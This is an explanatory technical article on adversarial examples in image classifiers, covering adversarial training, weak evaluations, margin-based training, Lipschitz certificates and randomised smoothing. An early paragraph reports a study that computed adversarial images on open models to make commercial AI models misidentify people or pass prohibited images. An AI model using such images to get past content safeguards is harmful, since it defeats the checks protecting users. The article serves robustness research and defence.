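# Large-margin training, Wasserstein adversarial training and certified robustness

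## Adversarial examples, tested defences and proved guarantees

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning system gets it wrong. The standard setting is image classification, where a neural network assigns a label to a picture. *Adversarial Robustness*, a 2018 conference tutorial by Mądry and Kolter, shows a photograph of a pig that a network labels correctly with 91% confidence. Adding 0.005 times a certain noise-like pattern changes the label to "airliner", with 99% confidence. The two photographs look the same to the eye. An algorithm computed the pattern for this purpose, and random noise that faint would very rarely have the same effect.

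Christian Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They also found that images built to fool one network often fool others, including networks with a different number of layers or different training data. According to the history in *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), Battista Biggio's group had independently found the same weakness, which they treated as a security problem.

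The practical stakes of adversarial examples looked modest for years, but they look larger now that people ask AI models to check photographs for them. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used existing attack methods to compute altered images on openly available vision models. They then showed the images to commercial systems whose internals they could not see, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make a system misidentify a person or let a prohibited image through, they succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time across six models.

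Two training methods aim to make networks provably resistant to adversarial examples. Large-margin training keeps the correct class's score well above the others in networks whose sensitivity to input changes is limited. Wasserstein adversarial training prepares a network for the worst of many possible shifts in its data. The value of such proofs depends on how a few terms are defined and on how well defences without proofs have worked.

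### Scores, loss and the attacker's options

A classifier for K classes computes K numbers from its input x, one score per class (many papers call them logits), and predicts the class with the highest score. Training needs a finer measure than right or wrong, and the usual choice is cross-entropy loss. It turns the scores z₁, …, z_K into probabilities, then takes the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class y:

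$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Suppose a picture of a cat gets a score of 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for frog. The cat's probability is about 0.71 and the loss is 0.35. If a change to the picture moves the scores to 2, 2.5 and 0, the prediction flips to dog and the loss rises to 1.02. When a prediction is wrong, the correct class has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least log 2, about 0.69. A proof that the loss stays below log 2 over a whole set of altered pictures therefore also proves that the classifier labels every picture in the set correctly.

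Which set, though? An attacker who may swap the pig for a photograph of an airliner will get the answer "airliner", and rightly so. Every claim about robustness therefore presupposes a threat model, the set of changes open to the attacker. Most work admits any change δ whose length is at most some ε, and measures length with one of two norms:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_d^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

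Both belong to a larger family, the ℓp norms, which Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, define in general form. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The ℓ∞ norm registers only the largest change to any one pixel. A grey image of four pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, is enough to show the difference:

| Image | Pixels | ℓ2 distance from original | ℓ∞ distance from original |
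|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Every pixel changed a little | 0.3, 0.4, 1.0, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| One pixel changed more | 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 allows the image with four small changes but not the one with a single larger change. An ℓ2 limit of 0.2 allows both.

On real images the two norms differ much more. CIFAR-10, a common benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers per image. The usual ℓ∞ limit there is 8/255, or eight brightness steps out of 255. An attacker who changes every number by the full eight steps moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, while a common ℓ2 limit on the same images is 0.5. A value of ε therefore means little unless the norm is known. A small norm is also only a proxy for "looks the same". Mądry and Kolter also list rotations and shifts, which can fool a network but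 change many pixels by a lot, so a norm limit of this size mostly excludes them.

### Training against an attack

The obvious defence is to train on attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this down as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

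Here θ is the network's parameters and 𝔼 is the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding, for each image, the allowed change that gives the highest loss. The trainer solves the outer minimum by adjusting θ to make the average of these losses as low as possible.

Solving the inner problem exactly would give the worst loss at an input, but the loss is a jagged function of the image. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) shows that finding the worst change is NP-hard for networks built from ReLU units, a common component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. This means no known algorithm can find the worst change efficiently in every case.

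Adversarial training makes do with an approximation, projected gradient ascent. (The literature calls it PGD, for projected gradient descent, although it climbs the loss.) For an ℓ∞ limit, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. The attack moves every pixel by α in that direction, and the projection Π then brings any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back within that limit. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within ε of each pixel's original value and took seven steps of 2/255. They then made an ordinary training update on the altered images instead of the originals.

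An attack that takes a single step needs less computation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced one in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and explained that it works because networks behave too much like linear functions. The arithmetic is easy to follow in a classifier that really is linear. If a classifier has two classes and a single score, w·x + b, whose sign decides the class, and each of its 3,072 weights has size 0.1, then moving every input number by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, or 307.2ε. At ε = 8/255 the shift is 9.6. A score of 5 already corresponds to more than 99% confidence, so thousands of changes too small to see can together reverse a confident prediction.

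Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on single-step attacks at larger ε overfit to those attacks and had no resistance to PGD. Their case for PGD was experimental. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and nearly all the runs ended at similar losses. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do no better, but they acknowledged that a rare point with much higher loss could exist where none of the runs came near it.

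### Why tests overstate robustness

Whatever change an attack finds is one allowed change among many, so the loss at that change cannot exceed the worst loss:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{attack}}, y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

An imperfect attack therefore gives a lower bound on the worst loss and an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the tester counts an image as robust whenever the attack fails, though a better attack might have succeeded. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that this is unusual in machine learning, because ordinary test loss is an unbiased estimate, while loss under attack errs toward making the model look more robust than it is.

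One of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, for example, correctly labels 87.3% of unmodified test images, 56.1% under the single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The bias also affects training, because adversarial training minimises the loss that its attack finds. That loss is only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, so reducing it does not guarantee that the worst-case loss falls too.

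Published tests often overstate a defence's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack and ran it on 49 networks from published defences. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases it was lower by more than ten percentage points. Uesato and colleagues reduced the robust accuracy of PixelDefend, which cleans up images before classifying them, from 75% to under 10%.

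Many of these failures have a numerical cause. When a network puts a probability of almost exactly 1 on the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction in which to change the input. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 can produce this effect without changing any predictions. Croce and Hein found one CIFAR-10 network with 89.48% accuracy against an attack guided by cross-entropy and 0% against one guided by ratios of score differences.

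AutoAttack became the standard test of robustness, but it too eventually overestimated a defence. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined networks that pair each class with a dummy class, where predicting the dummy counts as predicting the real class. AutoAttack searches for images on which the true class no longer scores highest. The easiest ones to find are those on which its dummy scores highest instead, and these still count as correct. An attack that lowered both scores at once cut the measured robust accuracy from 58.61% to 29.52%.

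An empirical defence, one that has only been tested against attacks, can still be good. Adversarial training has held up far better than most: AutoAttack reduced the measured robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network released by Mądry's group only from 47.04% to 44.04%. But the new figure is still an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy, and no number of failed attacks can establish a lower bound.

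### Certificates

A certificate is a computed bound, backed by a proof, that holds against every attack in the threat model, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. For a single input, the bound is usually a radius within which no change alters the prediction. Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which the proved radius is at least ε. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

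The accuracy guaranteed by a proof and the accuracy left after an attack are occasionally close. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein tested a network trained for certification. Its designers had proved that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32% for ℓ∞ changes up to 0.3, and AutoAttack reduced it to 93.96%. This leaves 64 of the 10,000 test images that were neither proved robust nor successfully attacked.

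The gap can also be wide because most certificates err on the safe side. An early example is the method in Wong and Kolter's *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2017). The internal states that a network can reach from slightly altered images form a complicated set, so the method encloses this set in a larger, simpler region and bounds the worst loss there. If the region contains no error, the input is safe. If it contains one, the error may lie in the added part, which no real image reaches. The method therefore catches every adversarial example but also raises some false alarms, so a failed certificate is no evidence that an attack exists. Lipschitz-bounded networks, the subject of Brau and colleagues' tutorial, can be certified with less computation, using the top score's lead over the others and a known limit on how fast scores can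 change.

Robustness and certifiability are separate properties, as Brau and colleagues stress, and a classifier can have either without the other. An adversarially trained network may resist every existing attack but still have no usable proof of robustness, because the available bounds on its behaviour are too loose. The linear classifier with 3,072 weights is certifiable but not robust. A one-line formula gives the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary, which is the smallest change that flips the prediction. For an input with a score of 1, the ℓ∞ distance is 1/307.2, or 0.0033, ignoring the limits of the pixel range. No method could improve on this certificate, because it is exact, yet it covers less than one brightness step out of 255.

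A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network classifies a picture of a pig as an airliner, a certificate at that image proves that the network will also classify every image within the certified radius as an airliner. A program that labels every image "cat" has a perfect certificate at any radius, but its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%, because a tenth of the test images are cats. Certified accuracy excludes stable mistakes only because the correct labels for the test set are known. In use, the correct labels are unknown, so a certificate can't help the user rule out a stable mistake.

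Certified accuracy is also an average over one test set, and it carries over to new inputs only to the extent that they come from the same source. One might therefore want to prove two kinds of guarantee. The first is a distance that a single input can move without its prediction changing. Large-margin training, in networks of limited sensitivity, aims to increase that distance. The second is a bound on the average loss when the data distribution shifts, either because conditions have changed or because an attacker moves some inputs a long way and leaves the rest alone. Sinha and colleagues prove such a bound over a Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution within a stated distance of the original. The bound can hold even when the model gets individual inputs from those distributions wrong.

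## What a margin is, and when a large one helps

The word "margin" has two meanings in this field, and a network can have a large margin in one sense and a tiny one in the other. The score margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

$$M(x,y) = z_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} z_j(x)$$

It is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong, and a single run of the network is enough to compute it. The distance to the decision boundary is the length of the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted class:

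$$d(x) = \min \{\, \|\delta\| : \text{the prediction at } x+\delta \text{ differs from the prediction at } x \,\}$$

An attacker whose changes are all shorter than d(x) cannot alter the prediction, so robustness depends on this distance. The score margin does not measure robustness directly, because scores have no fixed unit.

### The linear case

A linear classifier with two classes needs only one score, w·x + b, which is positive for class +1 and negative for class −1. If y is the correct class, the score margin is y(w·x + b). For example, if w = (3, 4) and b = −5, an input x = (3, 1) of class +1 has a score of 3·3 + 4·1 − 5 = 8.

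A change δ shifts this score by w·δ. For a given length, the most damaging change points in the opposite direction to w, and it lowers the score by ‖w‖ for each unit of distance. Here ‖w‖ is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the score reaches zero after a distance of 8/5 = 1.6, at the point (2.04, −0.28). In general, for straight-line distance,

$$d(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_2}$$

Multiplying w and b by 10 raises the score to 80, but it also raises ‖w‖ to 50, so the distance is still 1.6. The boundary and every prediction stay the same. Only the classifier's confidence changes, from about 99.97% to a number that a computer would print as 100%.

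When distance is measured with a different norm, the denominator becomes the dual of that norm. For ℓ∞ changes, the dual norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values, as in the earlier classifier with 3,072 weights. The distance in this example is then 8/7, or about 1.14.

### Support vector machines

Training for large distances on a linear classifier is an old idea. The support vector machine dates from 1992 and has roots in work of the 1960s, according to Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*. In its simplest form, it assumes that some straight boundary separates the two classes of training points, and it picks the boundary whose distance to the closest point is largest:

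$$\max_{w,b} \; \min_i \; \frac{y_i (w \cdot x_i + b)}{\|w\|_2}$$

Infinitely many pairs (w, b) describe the same boundary, since multiplying both by any positive number leaves it unchanged. The method therefore fixes the scale so that the closest points, the support vectors, have a score margin of exactly 1. Their distance to the boundary is then 1/‖w‖, so maximizing it means minimizing ‖w‖. If (3, 1) is a closest point in the example above, dividing w and b by 8 brings its score to 1 and ‖w‖ to 0.625, and its distance is still 1/0.625 = 1.6.

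When the classes overlap, no straight boundary gets every training point right. The usual remedy is to charge each point a hinge loss, where [a]₊ stands for a or zero, whichever is larger:

$$[\,1 - y(w \cdot x + b)\,]_+$$

The loss is zero for points with a score margin of at least 1 and rises linearly as the margin falls below 1. Scaling up w and b can lower this loss without moving the boundary. For example, a point with a score margin of 0.5 has a loss of 0.5, and multiplying w and b by 10 reduces that loss to zero. Support vector machines therefore add a penalty on ‖w‖.

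### The hinge loss under attack

A penalty on ‖w‖ also appears, without anyone putting it there by hand, when an attacker may move each input by up to ε. The worst hinge loss at one input is

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} [\,1 - y(w \cdot (x+\delta) + b)\,]_+ \;=\; [\,1 - y(w \cdot x + b) + \varepsilon \|w\|\,]_+$$

The derivation takes two steps. The value of [a]₊ never falls when a rises, so the attacker only has to make the expression inside the brackets as large as possible. The only part of it that depends on δ is −y w·δ, and its largest value over changes of length ε is ε‖w‖, which the attacker reaches by moving straight towards the boundary. (For other norms, ‖w‖ is again the dual norm.)

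For the point (3, 1), the formula gives these values:

| Attacker's limit ε | Worst loss, w = (3, 4), b = −5 | Worst loss after multiplying w and b by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 21 |

The worst-case loss is below 1 exactly when ε is less than 1.6, the point's distance from the boundary. A loss below 1 therefore certifies that the attacker can't push the point across the boundary, and for a linear classifier this certificate is exact. Scaling up the weights still lowers the loss of points that are already safe, but it now raises the loss of points that the attacker can push across the boundary. At ε = 2, for example, the loss rises from 3 to 21.

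Xu and colleagues considered this kind of attacker too pessimistic for training, because it moves every training point in its worst direction at once. They studied attackers with one budget for the whole training set. With such an attacker, the penalty on ‖w‖ appears once instead of at every point. A closely related result holds for Wasserstein balls.

### Why deep networks are harder

All of this depends on the score falling at the same rate everywhere. In a deep network the rate varies from place to place, and the boundary may be closest in a direction where the score hardly falls at first. No formula gives the distance to the boundary. For ReLU networks and ℓ∞ changes, it can be found by solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns (here, which units are switched on) must be whole numbers. But Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified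 Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, point out that this takes too much computation to do during training.

Ordinary training with cross-entropy loss rewards a large score margin, but as Fazlyab and colleagues note, a larger score margin need not mean a larger distance to the decision boundary if the scores change rapidly near it. Two methods from 2018 tried to increase the distance directly, using estimates of it. Neither yields a certificate, and both are now mainly of historical interest.

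### Estimating the distance from the local slope

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, treated the network as if it were linear around each training input. For the correct class y and a rival class i, they replaced both scores by their tangents at x. The distance at which the two tangents meet has the same form as in the linear case:

$$\tilde d_i(x) = \frac{|z_y(x) - z_i(x)|}{\|\nabla_x z_y(x) - \nabla_x z_i(x)\|_q}$$

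The numerator is the lead of one score over the other, and the denominator measures how fast the lead can change near x, in the dual norm q. The training loss then penalises any input whose estimated distance is less than a target m:

$$\max\Big\{0,\; m - \frac{z_y(x) - z_i(x)}{\|\nabla_x z_y(x) - \nabla_x z_i(x)\|_q}\Big\}$$

For a correctly classified input, the penalty is the amount by which the estimated margin falls short of the target, m. For a misclassified input, the estimated margin is negative, so the penalty is m plus the estimated distance back to the boundary. With several rival classes, the loss uses either the sum of the penalties or the largest one. The same loss also works at hidden layers, with the layer's values in place of the input.

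Differentiating a loss that already contains gradients takes a lot of computation, so Elsayed and colleagues recomputed the denominator at every step but treated it as a constant when updating the weights. Each update therefore raises the correct score's lead without directly reducing the slope. On MNIST, they found that this simplification made little difference to accuracy. Training took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy.

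The results were encouraging for their time. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy under a single-step attack with ε = 0.1 rose from 33% to 44%. The method also helped when 80% of the MNIST training labels were wrong, with its best version reaching 96.4% test accuracy, compared with 93.9% for cross-entropy. But the tests used only the single-step attack and its repeated version, and a tangent gives little information about what happens further away.

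The estimate can be far off. For example, suppose the input is a single number and the score margin after a change of δ is 1 − 0.1δ − δ². At δ = 0 the margin is 1 and the slope has size 0.1, so the estimated distance is 10. The true distance is about 0.95, because the curve bends downwards. If it bent upwards, the estimate would be too small. A certificate requires a guaranteed lower bound on the true distance, which a tangent at one point cannot provide.

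### Finding the boundary with an attack

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training replaces the tangent with a search. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, started from the shortest successful perturbation, δ*, whose length is by definition the distance to the boundary. Their aim was to minimise

$$\sum_{i \text{ correct}} \max\{0,\; d_{\max} - d(x_i)\} \;+\; \beta \sum_{j \text{ wrong}} L(x_j, y_j)$$

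The objective penalises correctly classified inputs whose distance to the decision boundary is below d_max, and applies an ordinary classification loss, weighted by β, to misclassified inputs. It raises the average distance, with a cap at d_max, whereas a support vector machine maximises the smallest distance in the training set.

d(x) is hard to increase directly because it is the solution to a search problem, and that solution changes whenever the network's weights change. Ding and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, lowering the loss at the boundary point x + δ* increases d(x). The linear example shows why. The boundary point closest to (3, 1) was (2.04, −0.28), with a score of zero. Raising b from −5 to −4 lifts the score there to 1, so that point is now inside class +1 and the boundary lies beyond it. The distance from (3, 1) to the boundary grows from 1.6 to 9/5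 = 1.8.

In practice, each round of training goes as follows:

1. Sort the batch into correctly and wrongly classified inputs.
2. For each correct input, run PGD with a limit equal to the distance found for that input in the previous pass through the data.
3. Search along the direction that PGD found, further out if the attack failed and closer in if it succeeded, until reaching the point where the prediction flips.
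4. If that point is closer than d_max, add it to the batch as a training example with the correct label.
5. Update the weights on the altered and original inputs together.

The advantage of MMA training over ordinary adversarial training is that it gives each input its own ε. With a single fixed ε, inputs much closer to the boundary than ε may gain nothing, because lowering the loss at distance ε does not necessarily move the boundary outwards. Ding and colleagues tracked 500 CIFAR-10 training images and found that 37.8% still had an estimated distance to the boundary below 0.05 after adversarial training at an ℓ2 limit of 2.5, compared with 20.4% after MMA training. Ordinary adversarial training with an ℓ∞ limit of 24/255 failed, with 10.9% accuracy on unmodified images, while MMA training with d_max = 32/255 reached 84.4%.

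However, the method depends on how good the search is. Like any attack, the search gives only an upper bound on the true distance, so it yields no certificate. Ding and colleagues' theorem relies on finding the shortest perturbation, which they acknowledged they could not guarantee.

Their own experiments show the effect. An early version of the method, trained without an extra loss on the original images, had 53.7% accuracy at 8/255 under PGD attacks computed on the network itself. When they added attacks computed on other networks, accuracy fell to 46.3%, so the first set of attacks had missed many adversarial examples. The final version scored 47.18% under the combined attacks, but Croce and Hein later measured 41.44% with AutoAttack. The adversarially trained network from Mądry's group scored higher on the same test, at 44.04%.

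### What a large score margin is worth

In some networks, the score margin can stand in for the distance to the decision boundary, which is much harder to find. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, using a strong attack to estimate the distance. In nearly all of the networks, inputs with larger score margins also tended to be further from the boundary, with a rank correlation as high as 0.86, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly. Within such a network, the score margin is an easy way to pick out the predictions most likely to be fragile.

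This finding is only about ranking, though, and it depends on the network. The two clear exceptions were an MMA-trained network and one trained with a later method that also increases distances directly. Even a good ranking within one network is not enough to convert scores to distances, let alone in a way that holds across networks.

Deliberately raising the score margin is even less promising. Kesidis, Miller and Xiang (2019), in *Notes on Margin Training and Margin p-Values for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, trained one CIFAR-10 network until every training image had a score margin of at least 50, and another until every one had at least 150. They tested both on single-step adversarial examples made with a third network. Both were 10.08% accurate, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. The attack was strong (ε = 0.1), so smaller perturbations might have revealed a difference.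 Tripling the weights and biases of a network's last layer triples all its score margins without moving the decision boundary.

Brau and colleagues plotted the score margin around a single CIFAR-10 image for two networks. The first, a standard 56-layer image classifier called ResNet-56, had a large margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. The second was a 1-Lipschitz network, which is designed so that its scores never move further than its input does. Its certified radius at the same image was about 0.24.

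In a 1-Lipschitz network, the score margin can shrink by at most √2 for each unit of distance, so a radius of 0.24 corresponds to a score margin of about 0.34. The ResNet's score margin was about 30 times larger, yet the distance to its boundary was less than a third of the 1-Lipschitz network's certified radius. One image can't show how common such cases are, but it is enough to refute the idea that a large score margin implies robustness. The comparison may even overstate the ResNet's robustness, because the plot covers only a flat slice through the space of images. The ResNet's boundary may be closer than 0.07 in some other direction, whereas the 1-Lipschitz network's certified radius holds in every direction.

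## From score margin to certified radius

A score margin turns into a guarantee once there is a limit on how fast the scores can change. Let F(x) be the list of all K scores at input x. The Lipschitz constant of F is the largest factor by which F can stretch the distance between two inputs. Equivalently, it is the smallest number L such that

$$\|F(x) - F(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x, x'$$

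For a smooth function with a single output, L is the steepest slope anywhere, a standard result included in the review by Luo and colleagues. The linear score with w = (3, 4) has slope 5 everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 5. Any number above L also satisfies the inequality, so a certificate can use an upper bound when the exact value is unavailable. The constant applies to the scores, not to the predicted class, which jumps from one label to another at the decision boundary.

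### The margin certificate

Suppose a network classifies x correctly with a score margin of M. Then no change shorter than

$$\frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can alter the prediction. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, gave a short proof. It compares the correct class y with one rival class j at a time. Say that a change δ lowers the score of y by a and raises the score of j by b. These are two entries in the list F(x + δ) − F(x), and the whole list has length at most L‖δ‖, so

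$$\sqrt{a^2 + b^2} \le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

The lead of y over j shrinks by a + b. Since 2(a² + b²) − (a + b)² = (a − b)², which is never negative,

$$a + b \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{a^2+b^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

The lead was at least M to begin with. If √2·L‖δ‖ is less than M, some of the lead is left, and the same goes for every other rival, so y still has the highest score. (In use, when nobody knows the correct label, the top-scoring class takes the place of y.)

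The √2 arises because an attacker reduces the lead most by lowering the correct score and raising the competing score by equal amounts. Using all of the movement L‖δ‖ to lower the correct score would reduce the lead by L‖δ‖. Splitting it equally moves each score by L‖δ‖/√2, or about 0.71 L‖δ‖, so the lead shrinks by √2 L‖δ‖, or about 1.41 L‖δ‖.

With L = 1 and top scores of 3.0 and 1.5, the margin is 1.5 and the certified radius is 1.5/√2, or about 1.06. At that distance, the first score could fall by 0.75 and the second rise by 0.75, leaving them tied at 2.25. A common benchmark radius for CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or about 0.141. Certifying that radius requires a margin of √2 × 0.141, or about 0.20, if L = 1, and about 2.0 if L = 10. Rescaling all the scores rescales L by the same factor, so the radius doesn't change.

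The constant depends on the norm. Brau and colleagues give the general form, in which √2 becomes 2 when inputs and scores are both measured in the ℓ∞ norm, because an ℓ∞ limit allows every score to change by the full amount.

The √2 allows for the worst possible pair of scores, and a certifier can often do better by bounding how fast each particular lead can change. If the last layer computes each score as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, with weights w_y for class y and w_j for class j, then the lead of y over j has a Lipschitz constant of at most

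$$L_j = L_{\text{sub}}\,\|w_y - w_j\|_2$$

where L_sub is the Lipschitz constant of everything before the last layer. Two classes with similar weights have scores that rise and fall together, so the lead of one over the other changes slowly. The test for a radius ε is then whether the lead over each rival j exceeds L_j ε.

### Bounding L one layer at a time

All this needs a number for L. The usual way to get one is to treat the network as a chain of simple functions. If f stretches distances by at most L₁ and g by at most L₂, then applying f and then g stretches them by at most L₁L₂:

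$$\|g(f(x)) - g(f(x'))\| \;\le\; L_2\,\|f(x) - f(x')\| \;\le\; L_2 L_1\,\|x - x'\|$$

A linear layer Wx + b stretches distances by at most ‖W‖, the spectral norm of W, which is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. The bias b drops out, since it is the same for both inputs. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so its constant is 1. For a network with n linear layers and ReLUs in between, therefore,

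$$L \;\le\; \|W_1\|\,\|W_2\| \cdots \|W_n\|$$

This bound is valid for any such network, but it is usually far too high for one with ordinary training. It is calculated as if the direction each layer stretches most always came out aligned with the direction the next layer stretches most. For example, one layer might double the first of two numbers and halve the second, and the next layer might halve the first and double the second. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4. But together they return any pair of positive numbers unchanged, and the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs of layers in a row, the product is more than a million, while the true constant is still 1.

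The certificate is of little use on a network that wasn't trained with it in mind. Tsuzuku and colleagues compared the product bound with an estimate of L on a small image classifier. Their estimate was the steepest slope they could find, which can only be too low, so the real gap may be smaller than they reported. After ordinary training, the bound was about 40 times the estimate. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the median length of the adversarial changes they found was 0.97. Most of that difference came from multiplying the layers' constants. After training that rewarded a large margin relative to the bound, the bound was only 1.42 times the estimate, and the median certified radius rose to 1.02.

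### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gets its Lipschitz bound without looking inside the network. It takes any classifier f and replaces it with a vote. The procedure makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, runs f on all of them, and predicts the class that comes up most often. Let p_A be the winner's share of the vote and p_B the runner-up's, as they would be with infinitely many copies. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the winner stays the same for every change shorter than

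$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. It turns 50% into 0, 90% into 1.28 and 99% into 2.33.

Their proof used a result from statistical testing, but the margin argument gives the same radius. The original classifier may flip between classes over a tiny distance, but the vote shares change gradually because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs are almost the same collection of images. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, proved that each vote share, once transformed by Φ⁻¹, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) contains an independent proof.

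To see where 1/σ comes from, consider all classifiers that give class A the same share p at x. When the input moves by δ, the share falls furthest for a classifier whose boundary is flat and at right angles to δ. Its new share is

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

so the transformed share falls by exactly ‖δ‖/σ, and no other classifier does worse. The rest is the argument about margins again. The winner's transformed share falls by at most ‖δ‖/σ and the runner-up's rises by at most ‖δ‖/σ, so a gap of Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) lasts for at least σ/2 times its size. The divisor is 2 instead of √2 because the limit applies to each share separately, and both can move at the full rate.

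For σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the certified radius is 0.64. Salman and colleagues also bounded the plain vote share, without the transformation. Its Lipschitz constant is at most about 0.80/σ, which certifies a radius of only 0.25 for the same vote. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) derives a radius for the same procedure that is also smaller than R. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote shares alone cannot certify a radius larger than R, because for any change longer than R, some classifier with the same shares at x would change its smoothed prediction.

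Smoothing is attractive because it assumes nothing about f, which can be a network of any size or design. But nobody can compute a neural network's vote shares exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them by sampling. They used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p_A, then used one minus that limit as the upper limit for p_B. This took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a 2018 graphics card, whereas a Lipschitz certificate takes one run of the network.

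The certified radius grows slowly with the number of samples. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the radius is about 2.5σ, and with 100,000 copies it is only 3.8σ. A larger σ raises this maximum radius, but the noise hides more of the image, so accuracy falls.

The guarantee is also probabilistic. Cohen and colleagues allowed a 0.1% chance for each image that unlucky noise would produce a false certificate, so a test set of 10,000 images could contain up to ten false certificates on average. Predicting without certifying takes far fewer samples, but the program sometimes abstains because the vote is too close. On ImageNet it abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples and on 1% with 10,000. The theorem guarantees which class wins the vote within the certified radius but not by how much, so an attacker can make abstentions much more frequent, even with changes inside that radius,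 by altering the input until the vote is nearly tied.

### When the number for L is too low

A Lipschitz certificate is deterministic, but it depends on a program computing a true upper bound on L. If the computed bound is too low, the radius is too large and the certificate may be false. Power iteration, the most common way of computing a spectral norm, errs on the low side. It starts with a random vector v, repeatedly replaces it with WᵀWv, and takes ‖Wv‖/‖v‖ as its estimate. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that W stretches most. Until it gets there, W stretches it by less than the maximum, so the estimate approaches the spectral norm from below.

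Gram iteration approaches it from above. It replaces the matrix itself with WᵀW, which squares the spectral norm, and repeats this n times. It then takes the Frobenius norm of the result (the square root of the sum of all squared entries), which is never less than the spectral norm, and undoes the squaring with n square roots. For a matrix that doubles the first of two numbers and leaves the second alone, the true spectral norm is 2, and the two methods give:

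| Rounds | Power iteration from v = (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

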